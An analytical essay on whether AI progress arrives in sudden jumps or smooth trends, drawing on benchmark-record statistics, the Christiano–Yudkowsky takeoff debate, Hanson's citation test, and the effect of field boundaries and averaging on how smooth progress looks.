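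The rate also depends on what "recent" means. The one-in-60 figure compares each improvement with the typical size at that point in the record. Tenfold gains are more common, about one in 15 under the model's assumptions, when each improvement is compared with only the one before it, because that one may have been unusually small.

On this scale, AlexNet's gain, the most famous jump in image recognition, was 4.7 times the previous year's. Under the model, a gain that far above the typical size has about a one in ten chance, so AlexNet's was unusual but not extraordinary. The comparison is inexact because an annual contest isn't quite the same as a running list of records.

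If one in fifty improvements is large, Erdil and Sevilla's collection of 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks should contain about 31 large ones. If no benchmark had more than one, 7% of the benchmarks would have had a large improvement. The estimates for large robust jumps in other technologies were 8% to 32%, but those records were much longer and the threshold was different.

The size of a jump in years depends on how often the record falls. In the model, a few large gains pull the average improvement up to 1.8 times the typical one. A gain ten times the typical one, which happens once in 60 improvements, therefore equals 5.6 average improvements. After subtracting the time since the previous record, that is a notable jump of 4.6 years if the record falls once a year, but a fairly modest 2.3 years if it falls twice a year.

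Christiano also claimed that most progress doesn't come from giant jumps. The model supports this, since gains of at least ten times the typical size account for about 15% of all progress in log-odds. Progress is still very uneven, with the largest fifth of improvements accounting for nearly 60% of it.

How often people see a large gain also depends on how many benchmarks they follow. At a rate of one large gain per fifty improvements, a benchmark that improves twice a year has a large gain every 25 years, which is longer than most benchmarks last. A subfield with 100 such benchmarks has four a year. Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be describing this subfield correctly if one was thinking of a typical benchmark and the other of the year's most surprising results.

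The calculation wrongly treats improvements as independent. One new method can raise the record on dozens of benchmarks within months, as may have happened in language processing in 2018 and 2019, so the 31 large gains could come from 31 separate advances or from three or four. The model also doesn't account for how many people worked on each benchmark. It gives an average over all benchmarks, from crowded to neglected, while Christiano's claim is about the crowded ones.

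### The effort behind the records

Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote the estimates of better methods in vision and language models, compared progress with effort in a 2020 master's thesis. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes the method and results. Besiroglu measured effort by counting the different people who published on each subfield, and measured progress on standard benchmarks, including 56 measures for computer vision.

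The number of vision researchers rose about tenfold, but progress didn't speed up, so progress per researcher must have fallen by roughly 90%. Language processing and machine learning on graphs (networks of connected items) also gained researchers with no visible increase in the pace of progress.

A falling yield per researcher is perfectly compatible with smooth progress:

**yearly progress = number of researchers × progress per researcher**

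A score rises by 2 points a year whether 100 researchers each add 0.02 points or 1,000 each add 0.002. Computer chips are the best-known case of steady progress sustained by growing research effort. According to Clancy, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year while the research effort behind it increased nearly twentyfold from 1971.

But the thesis doesn't show that progress was smooth, because a few large gains can produce the same average pace as many small ones. The number of authors is also a rough measure of the effort on any one benchmark.

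The measured fall in research productivity depends partly on how the field is defined. For corn and soybeans, research effort rose more than twentyfold if we count only work on breeding and engineering better crops, but about sixfold if we include work on pesticides and fertilisers. Crop yield growth is the same in both calculations, so productivity falls much more under the narrower definition.

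A steady pace is a little surprising even with more researchers. Suppose each attempt at a record were a random draw from a fixed pool of possible results. Once the record is in the best 10% of the pool, it takes ten attempts on average to beat it. The new record will be in the best 5% or so, and beating that takes about twenty. Erdil and Sevilla show that if people make attempts at a constant rate, each wait between records should be about 2.7 times as long as the one before. In the actual data, the waits stayed about the same or lengthened slowly.

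A rapidly growing number of attempts could explain this. Erdil and Sevilla doubt it, because anyone free to choose both the pool and the number of attempts can make the theory fit any record. Another explanation is that the pool improves as people learn from each other. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) supports this with data from several kinds of contest, including Formula 1 races at 41 circuits. In these contests, the average attempt gets better over time as well as the best one, though the improvement is modest.

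Yudkowsky thinks the decisive advance could come from a group outside the mainstream, so it also matters who makes the attempts. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (2021), Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues studied about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks and traced the links between the researchers and institutions behind them. Communities were more likely to improve the record if they combined different kinds of institution and kept working on the same benchmark. According to Ott and colleagues, the study found that long-standing collaborations between American or Asian universities and companies such as Google or Facebook dominated both the records and the jumps.

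This is mild evidence against Yudkowsky's picture. But the study used popular benchmarks, with about 80 results each, and a neglected line of work wouldn't have a popular benchmark. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues caution against applying the study's findings to other benchmarks.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also recommend looking at results below the record, which most surveys leave out. In 2012, those results were better evidence of AlexNet's lead than the trend line was.

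### Do citations measure jumps?

Robin Hanson suggested a test that doesn't require benchmarks. He calls progress "lumpy" if it arrives in a few large pieces instead of many small ones. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), he argued that larger advances should attract more citations, so in a lumpy field a few papers should have an unusually large share of the citations.

Hanson cited a study that compared papers from the same discipline and year. When its researchers divided each paper's citations by the average for its discipline, most disciplines had nearly the same distribution. Hanson reasoned that if machine learning were much lumpier than other fields, its distribution should stand out. He predicted that it wouldn't, but he didn't test this on machine-learning papers.

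The main objection is that citations don't measure performance. Hanson himself raised one version of it, which is that researchers might cite papers according to their rank within a field. Suppose the best advance is twice as large as the next best in one field and fifty times as large in another. If the top paper gets the same share of citations in both, the two fields will look equally lumpy when judged by citations. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness before he accepted it.

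Citations have other problems as a measure of progress. The study Hanson used also found that papers with many citations tend to attract more, so a small early lead can grow into a large one. A convenient dataset can collect thousands of citations without improving any score, and a large advance that a company keeps secret collects none. Even a careful version of the test would therefore measure how researchers share credit more than how fast systems improve.

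Hanson's point about single cases is stronger. Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson answered that one very large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes vary in size, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he granted that AlphaGo was a lump but thought it was in line with the past 70 years of computer science. Erdil and Sevilla's model fits this view fairly well, because in it, very large gains occasionally occur even when nothing about the field has changed.

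### Benchmarks since the surveys

The curves that Ott and colleagues sorted end in mid-2021, and Erdil and Sevilla's data end in November 2021. Neither survey covers reasoning models or the general-purpose systems that now set most of the important records.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that developers now establish what their models can do mainly through press releases and blog posts that highlight results on selected benchmarks. If companies choose the benchmarks on which their new models gained the most, a survey of these announcements will overcount jumps, even if every published score is accurate.

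Newer surveys mostly study saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 of them as highly saturated. They compared the best model with the fifth best:

**saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference**

An index near 1 means that the top models are too close together for the benchmark to separate them.

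The result depends heavily on how one estimates the error. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few huge benchmarks wouldn't dominate. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88% on 1,000 questions, the index is 0.94, which they class as very high. With the full number, it would be 0.13, which is low. When they used the full number for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks barely changed. So "nearly half" is a rough figure, but we can be more confident about which benchmarks are closest to saturation.

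Saturation limits the size of any further jump in raw score, and it can look the same as stagnation, which is Akhtar and colleagues' term for top models scoring alike but well below the ceiling. They note that a new kind of model, such as one that reasons at length, can restart progress on a stagnant benchmark. Their index can't reliably distinguish saturation from stagnation because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling.

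Even a perfectly recorded jump might be a different size on a similar test. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, researchers trained the main ImageNet-era networks on a very different collection of images and found that they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy scores, however, don't carry over even between similar datasets. We can therefore be more confident that AlexNet would have come first on another set of photographs than that it would have led by the same margin. For language models, even the order is less stable, partly because some were trained on more practice material than others.

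Two recent reviews disagree somewhat about how much to worry about sudden gains. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that general capabilities tend not to jump, and that dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare and may come from the way researchers measure them. One reason it gives is that most reported jumps don't exceed 50 percentage points, but that is a very high threshold, since AlexNet's gain was 9.4 points. The reported jumps are also between smaller and larger models, not between years, so we can't calculate a yearly rate from them.

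The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that overall performance improves steadily but puts more weight on the exceptions. Its example is adding large numbers, which models suddenly did much better when prompted to work step by step. The models themselves hadn't changed, so nobody could have predicted the gain from trends in model size or compute.

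## Why crowded fields might be smoother, and where to draw the line around a field

None of these surveys separates crowded benchmarks from neglected ones, so the case for expecting fewer jumps in crowded fields still depends heavily on an argument about how research works. It also depends on where one draws the line around a field, because that can determine whether an advance looks like the work of many people or a few.

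### How a crowd could prevent jumps

When many teams are searching, they tend to find each idea while its advantage is still small. Suppose an untried idea is no better than the standard method today, but its advantage grows by 2 points a year as computers get faster. Each team has a 1% chance of trying it each year. With ten teams, the chance that at least one tries it in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. The average wait is therefore about ten years, by which time the idea gives a gain of about 20 points. With 300 teams, the yearly chance is 95%, so a team usually tries the idea within a year or so, when the gain is about 2 points.

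These numbers are invented, but some real ideas become more valuable with time. For example, the transformer's advantage over older recurrent networks grew with the amount of compute.

The calculation assumes that the teams choose what to try independently. If 290 of the 300 only refine the standard method, as Yudkowsky suspected of most people in machine translation, the field will find new ideas as slowly as a field of ten teams. A commenter on Sempere's survey made a similar point about books. When the printing press was invented, people were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year with roughly 25,000 person-years of labour, but presumably very little of that labour went into finding a better way to make books.

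More people would make a field's progress faster, and might also make it smoother, partly because each discovery becomes worth fewer years of progress. Suppose every discovery adds 5 points. A small field that makes one discovery every five years gains 1 point a year, so each discovery is worth five years of average progress. A field that makes four discoveries a year gains 20 points a year, so the same 5-point step is worth three months.

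Adding people to a field makes progress smoother only if discoveries are roughly similar in size. If one discovery in a thousand contributes more than all the others together, adding people brings it sooner, but it still causes a sudden jump. Carl Shulman argued during the 2021 debate that in past technology, including computer science, progress has been spread across enough discoveries for the law of large numbers to work fairly well when thousands or millions of people contribute.

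Christiano himself puts more weight on rival approaches. Most new approaches start out worse than the old one and need work to catch up. In a small field, people may ignore a new approach until it breaks the record. In a large one, he expects somebody to notice it earlier and give it a good fraction of the investment the old approach receives. His examples are solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning.

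For instance, suppose an old method scores 60 and gains 2 points a year, while a new one scores 40 and gains 8. The new method catches up after three years and four months, at a score of about 67. If both methods' scores are public throughout, the record starts rising faster then but doesn't jump, and anyone who plots both lines can predict the crossing. If the new method's developers publish nothing until six years have passed, the record jumps from 72 to 88, which is equal to eight years of progress at the old rate.

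Neural translation was fairly close to the public version. Its first systems scored below the phrase-based contest winner, and later systems passed it in several steps.

Christiano thought in 2021 that when something seemed to appear suddenly in a large field, it usually came from a private project that had put in perhaps 20 person-years before announcing anything. He also thought such projects were becoming rarer. The second claim now looks doubtful, since METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 relied partly on models that nobody outside the company could use.

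Rivals may also have less time to react in software than in other industries. An aircraft designer has to solve thousands of practical problems to turn an idea into a useful machine. A programmer can leave many such problems to existing processors and operating systems, so a new method may go from worse than the old one to better within months.

A new method's poor start could make the eventual change more abrupt. Christiano said that cars replaced horses slowly, and that there were many bad cars before there were usable ones. A commenter answered that few people work on a new method while it is worse than the old one, so many easy gains remain when more people start working on it. On both accounts, the trend has a kink when the new method overtakes the old one, but they differ over how fast the new method improves and how much warning people get beforehand.

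### Does crowding cause smooth progress or follow from it?

The commenter who questioned why more people would mean smoother progress also suggested that the causation runs the other way, with smooth progress attracting people to a field. If a field has many small, worthwhile improvements to make, it can employ a lot of people, because they don't need exceptional ability to contribute. Most people who enter a field with only a few large improvements will achieve nothing, and few will stay.

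On Christiano's account, the number of people working on AI is a reason to expect few jumps in the future. On the reversed account, it is mostly evidence that the present methods still have many small improvements left, and much weaker evidence about what will happen when somebody finds a different method.

Both accounts predict that crowded fields will look smoother in a survey, so a survey can't show which is right. A better test would be to look at a field that became crowded for an outside reason, such as a government programme or a rich company's interest in publicity. If crowding causes smoothness, progress in that field should become smoother after the newcomers arrive, but if crowding only results from smoothness, progress should stay as jumpy as before.

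The cases here don't provide that test. Institutions joined the ImageNet contest in large numbers after AlexNet had shown that gains were possible, as the reversed account predicts. DeepMind did bring outside money to Go and protein structure prediction, but each field then produced its most famous result and soon had little room left for improvement, so neither had a crowded period long enough to examine.

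Both explanations can be true. People may enter a field because progress is easy, and then use up the easy progress. In that case crowding is a real reason to expect smaller jumps, but a survey that compares crowded fields with neglected ones will exaggerate its effect.

### The objection about boundaries

The same commenter mainly objected that one can explain away any failure of the theory. When a small startup beats large companies, one can say the field was uncrowded because no other firm was working on that particular problem. But the startup also belonged to the software industry, which was very crowded. Likewise, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but rather more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships.

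The commenter then imagined a small group that suddenly builds transformative AI with some new "Technology X". A defender of the gradual view could reply that AI was a crowded field but Technology X was not, so the theory had never ruled this out. The theory predicts nothing if its defenders can always reply this way.

Christiano answered by defining the field by its goal. He claimed that a valuable goal attracts many people, who may pursue quite different approaches, and that most progress toward such goals is gradual on most measures. He said he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at a task people care a lot about, though he thought this sometimes happened and accounted for a minority of progress.

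This is a good answer to the Technology X defence. If the goal is crowded, the jump counts against him even if only one team was using the winning method. So AlexNet can't be excused on the grounds that few contestants used convolutional networks, or AlphaFold on the grounds that DeepMind's design was new. AlphaFold can still be excused if too little money and effort were going into predicting protein structures by any method.

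Defining a field by its goal still leaves open how broad the goal should be. Labelling photographs is part of interpreting images, which is part of making useful software. Christiano said his claim should hold even for a goal as broad as making money. But the broader the goal, the harder it is to see the effect of any single invention, so smooth progress toward a very broad goal is weak evidence for his claim.

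Ajeya Cotra explained that, on Christiano's view, the Wright brothers' first flight was not a jump in the relevant sense, because many people were trying to lower the cost of travelling a mile, while almost nobody was trying to increase the height flown. Yudkowsky responded that earlier machines didn't fly and this one did, and that nobody at the time could have predicted it by studying the travel industry. Cotra's measure, the cost of travelling a mile, is the better one for judging effects on travel, but it would not have helped anyone predict whether a machine would fly that year.

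Another participant defended the gradual view against the startup example by saying that we should count every startup, including the failures. If startups as a group earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, that would count heavily against the gradual view. If they earned 10%, the winners would just be the lucky outcomes of an ordinary risky investment.

The commenter replied that progress can be smooth in expectation and still come in jumps. A lottery ticket has a steady expected value until the draw, and then it is worth either nothing or a fortune. An efficient market in research projects would remove predictable profits but still leave room for surprises.

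The two sides ended this exchange closer than they began. The commenter guessed that new ideas usually cause kinks, because the first working version is only slightly better than what came before. Christiano said this was broadly compatible with his view, and that they mainly differed on how long people would notice a new approach before it overtook the old one. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years but unlikely within five. The evidence five years later mildly favours him, since nearly all large language models are still built on transformers, although companies now train many of them to reason at length.

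He was also less confident than the objection assumed. He put roughly 30% probability on fast takeoff and 10–20% on the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expected.

### What averaging does

The most useful reply to the boundary objection came from another participant, who said that narrow fields should be jumpier than broad ones. A broad field averages over many narrow ones, so their surprises partly cancel. The commenter who raised the objection agreed that this made sense.

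Suppose each subfield has a 10% chance every year of a 10-point jump and otherwise stands still. It gains 1 point a year on average, and its standard deviation, the typical distance of a year's gain from that average, is

**10 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 3 points**

If a field consists of 20 such subfields, all independent and equally weighted, its average also rises by 1 point a year, but the standard deviation falls to 3 ÷ √20, or 0.67 points. If all 20 always jump in the same year, it stays at 3. For cases in between,

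**standard deviation of the average = σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)**

Here σ is the standard deviation of one subfield, n is the number of subfields, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. A correlation of 0 means a jump in one subfield is unrelated to jumps in the others, and a correlation of 1 means they always jump together.

| Correlation | Average of 20 subfields | Average of 200 subfields |
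| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 1.61 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Even a modest correlation between subfields removes most of the benefit of averaging over more of them. With a correlation of 0.25, going from 20 subfields to 200 hardly makes the average any smoother, because its standard deviation can't fall below σ × √ρ, which is 1.5 points here.

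Whether most progress comes from jumps, which Christiano denies, also depends in this model on where we draw the boundary of the field. Every point of progress in a subfield comes from a 10-point jump, but each jump adds only half a point to the average of 20 subfields. If the subfields are independent, the average rises by 2.5 points or more in only about one year in 23. Progress therefore comes entirely from jumps in a single subfield but mostly from small steps in the average.

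In some historical cases, though, the narrower field seems to have progressed more smoothly. Aircraft speed, for example, rose more smoothly than the record for crossing the Atlantic. This is because the record reflects whichever method is best, so it can jump when a new method first becomes able to do the task, even if every method is improving steadily. Dividing a field by task therefore tends to reveal jumps that often disappear when it is divided by method.

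A smooth curve for one method can also be useless for forecasting the wider field. Gwern pointed out that breeders have made horses about a quarter faster since the mid-nineteenth century. Someone who carefully extended that trend would have predicted the speed of horses correctly but badly underestimated how fast transport would become.

### When some subfields matter more than others

The commenter accepted the averaging argument but asked how to weight the subfields. The Manhattan Project might have been a small jump in military technology when averaged over rifles, ships, radios and everything else, but its effect on the war and on what came after was much larger than that average suggests. If the importance of inventions is heavy-tailed, with a few making up much of the total, an average weighted by importance will still be jumpy.

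With unequal weights and independent subfields, the formula becomes

**standard deviation of the average = σ × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)**

The weights w add up to 1. If one of the 20 subfields has half the weight and the other 19 share the rest equally, the standard deviation is 1.5 points, compared with 0.67 for equal weights. The field is then only about as smooth as one with four equally weighted subfields.

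Uneven jump sizes are less of a problem than uneven importance. In Erdil and Sevilla's model of benchmark records, the largest fifth of improvements supply nearly 60% of the progress. Even so, the average of 20 independent improvements with typical variation in size would usually be within about a third of its expected value, so averaging can smooth out that much unevenness if the benchmarks all count equally.

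Christiano and his critics also disagreed about whether it is reassuring if jumps account for only a small share of progress. He found it implausible that more than 30% of progress comes from outsiders leaping past the competition. For well-studied algorithmic problems, such as scheduling tasks or finding the best route through a network, he guessed that big jumps supplied around 10% of progress on a logarithmic scale, though he said he didn't know the subject deeply. A commenter answered that the share could be far below 30% and still include the few inventions that matter most. For example, someone investing in horses in the late nineteenth century could have cited the same low percentage and still lost everything to cars.

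This is the strongest argument for weighting by importance, but we usually learn how important a subfield was only after the jump. In 2017 the transformer was a modest improvement in translation, and nobody weighting subfields by what was known then would have given it much of the total, though it dominates the decade when weighted by its later effect on language models.

Choosing weights afterwards also counts the same surprise twice. A jump makes its subfield famous and valuable, so the subfield gets a large weight, which makes the jump look even bigger. Weights chosen beforehand will miss some future breakthroughs like the transformer, but they at least make it possible to test the gradual view.

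### Do subfields now move together?

Until recently each subfield had its own systems, so even a shared method reached them at different times. Deep networks transformed image recognition in 2012, translation in about 2016, Go between 2015 and 2017, and protein structure prediction from 2018. If one method gives four subfields a 10-point jump each, their average score rises by 1.25 points a year when the jumps are spread evenly over eight years, but by 10 points at once when they all happen in the same year.

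People use a general-purpose model for many of these tasks from the day it is released, which removes the delay and should raise the correlation between subfields.

Factor analysis is the usual way to measure such a pattern. It looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that explain why some scores rise and fall together. If one factor explains nearly all the variation between models, a model that is better at programming is nearly always better at mathematics and everything else.

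Epoch's Capabilities Index is close to a factor analysis with one factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found in 2025 that a single capability score for each model reproduces most benchmark results well. The remaining errors follow a pattern, which suggests at least one smaller factor.

This does not show that subfields jump together, because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and that alone produces a dominant factor. Suppose 20 subjects each improve by 10 points a year for ten years, with independent errors of about 3 points around each trend line. The scores in any two subjects will have a correlation of 0.99, and one factor will explain 99% of the variation. The errors are still independent, so they largely cancel in the average.

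Jumps depend on the correlation between subjects' departures from their trends. If we had data on those departures, we could use factor analysis to answer the question directly. When every pair of subjects has the same correlation, the expression under the square root in the averaging formula is also the share of variation that one factor explains. If one factor explained half of the variation in the yearly departures, the average's standard deviation would be 71% of a single subject's.

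David Owen's forecasts for earlier models had errors of 18 points for a single language task and 6 for an average of 23. Under the formula, those figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.07 between errors on different tasks, which suggests that most surprises before 2024 were specific to one task. Even with a correlation that low, the error would not fall much below 5 points, however many similar tasks were averaged.

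Reasoning models were then a clear surprise that affected several measures at once. When they arrived, the pace of progress changed on three of the four measures Epoch examined, though those three overlap in what they test.

Performance also still varies by subject. GPT-6 Astra was stronger in mathematics than in software engineering, and Claude Mythos Preview stood out on cyber tasks but apparently not on a general index.

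So the correlation has probably risen since the days of specialised programs, especially for changes in how companies train their models, but it is clearly below 1. A broad index will still hide some jumps in particular subjects, but it will do less to smooth out a change that affects all of them.

Release dates can also make progress correlated across subjects. A company that releases one model a year delivers a year of progress in every subject on the same day, even if its researchers worked on each subject separately. Averaging over companies helps smooth these jumps because their releases fall in different months, but averaging over subjects does not.

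### Five ways to divide a field

Dividing the field by benchmark gives the most precise answer, because the task and the scoring rule are fixed. It is also the narrowest division, so it should show the most jumps, although a benchmark near its ceiling can't show a large one.

Dividing a field by task means combining several benchmarks for the same job, such as recognising objects in different kinds of pictures. This comes closest to Christiano's definition of a field by its goal. Somebody has to choose which benchmarks to include and how much each one counts.

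Dividing a field by method means tracking one approach wherever people use it. This can give early warning, as it did for anyone watching convolutional networks in 2011. But there are always many methods to watch, and it's easy to pick the right one in hindsight. New components can also seem more important than their effect on the final product would justify. MOSFETs, the type of transistor in modern chips, were at first slower and less reliable than the type they later replaced. According to figures cited in the discussion of Sempere's survey, the cost of computing fell at about the same rate before and after MOSFETs were invented in 1959.

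A field can be divided by spending, which means grouping work by the money, labour or compute behind it. Testing Christiano's claim requires this division because the claim is about effort, but data on spending are usually poor. One can at least compare systems with similar resources, as Brundage did for AlphaGo.

Dividing the field by statistical factor means grouping tasks whose scores are correlated across systems. This avoids arguments about names, but it only works if the same systems have been run on many different tests. The factors also depend on which tests people have written, so ten programming benchmarks and one image benchmark will produce a factor that mostly reflects programming.

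| Division | AlexNet | AlphaGo | AlphaFold 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | 3 to 4 years ahead on ImageNet | 2015 version 0 to 1 year ahead in Go, AlphaGo Zero 9 to 11 | 1 to 5 years ahead on the hardest proteins (linear scale) |
| Task | Probably smaller, as similar networks had won other recognition contests | AlphaGo Zero's jump roughly halved if chess has equal weight | Smaller, as predictions of protein complexes improved only slightly that year |
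| Method | Probably smaller, as convolutional networks had been improving for years | No earlier trend for Go programs trained only by self-play | About 1 year ahead of the 2016–2018 pace, when deep networks were spreading |
| Spending | Still a jump, with only two graphics cards | 2015 version up to 1 year behind, AlphaGo Zero 7 to 9 years ahead | Unclear, as a rich laboratory had joined a few hundred academics |
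| Statistical factor | No result, as contestants did one task | No result, for the same reason | No result, for the same reason |

The entries without numbers are judgements, because nobody has built the combined measures they would need. AlphaGo Zero's jump remains notable under every division of the field that lets us measure its size, so it isn't just a product of a narrow boundary. The size of AlphaFold 2's jump varies fivefold even on a single benchmark, depending on which earlier rounds set the trend, so the choice of boundary is not the main source of doubt.

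The method row deserves the least weight in judging Christiano's claim. It helps explain why a jump happened and may show who could have predicted it. But using the row to deny that there was a jump is the same argument as saying that nobody else was working on Technology X.

### Fixing the boundary in advance

Both sides can exploit the freedom to choose a measure. Korzekwa complained of "reference class tennis", in which people answer an example by switching to a more convenient comparison. He wrote that if people could change measures mid-debate, he could reply that the first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the delay in sending a signal across the ocean more than ten-million-fold as soon as it was switched on. That sounds far more dramatic than the 2,085-year jump that AI Impacts attributes to the same cable when measuring the time to send a short message.

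The remedy is to write down the field, the measure, the weights and the earlier trend before looking at the new result. The field should be a goal people are pursuing, not the method one of them used, and the measure should be one they are already trying to improve. Whoever reports the result should then give it for that field, for a narrower division and for a broader one.

A description of the field should also state the period being judged. A commenter on Sempere's survey accepted a 24% chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but thought the chance of one just as AI reached human level was below 5%. Both estimates can be right because a jump could come at many other times.

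Cyber tasks come fairly close to following this rule, because the UK AI Security Institute had a trend before Mythos appeared and people were trying to improve what it measured. A full report would give the result on the Institute's trend, on one particular kind of attack, and on a general index. Readers could then see that Mythos was far ahead in one subject and about average overall, without arguing over which of these was the real field.

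Cotra made a similar suggestion to Yudkowsky in 2021. They could choose a set of benchmarks, and he could bet that more than a certain number would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the idea in principle but doubted that he and Christiano could agree on what counted as a break. He also expected most benchmark trends to continue in the short run, partly because researchers aim their work at the benchmarks.

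The terms of such a bet would also have to account for correlation between the benchmarks. Suppose the gradual view gives each of 20 benchmarks a 10% chance of breaking upward during the period. If the benchmarks are independent, the chance of six or more breaks is about 1%, so that result would be strong evidence against the view. If all 20 always break together, the chance is 10%, and the same result would be much weaker evidence. Benchmarks that test the same few general-purpose models fall somewhere between those cases, so the bettors should agree on a correlation before they agree on the odds.
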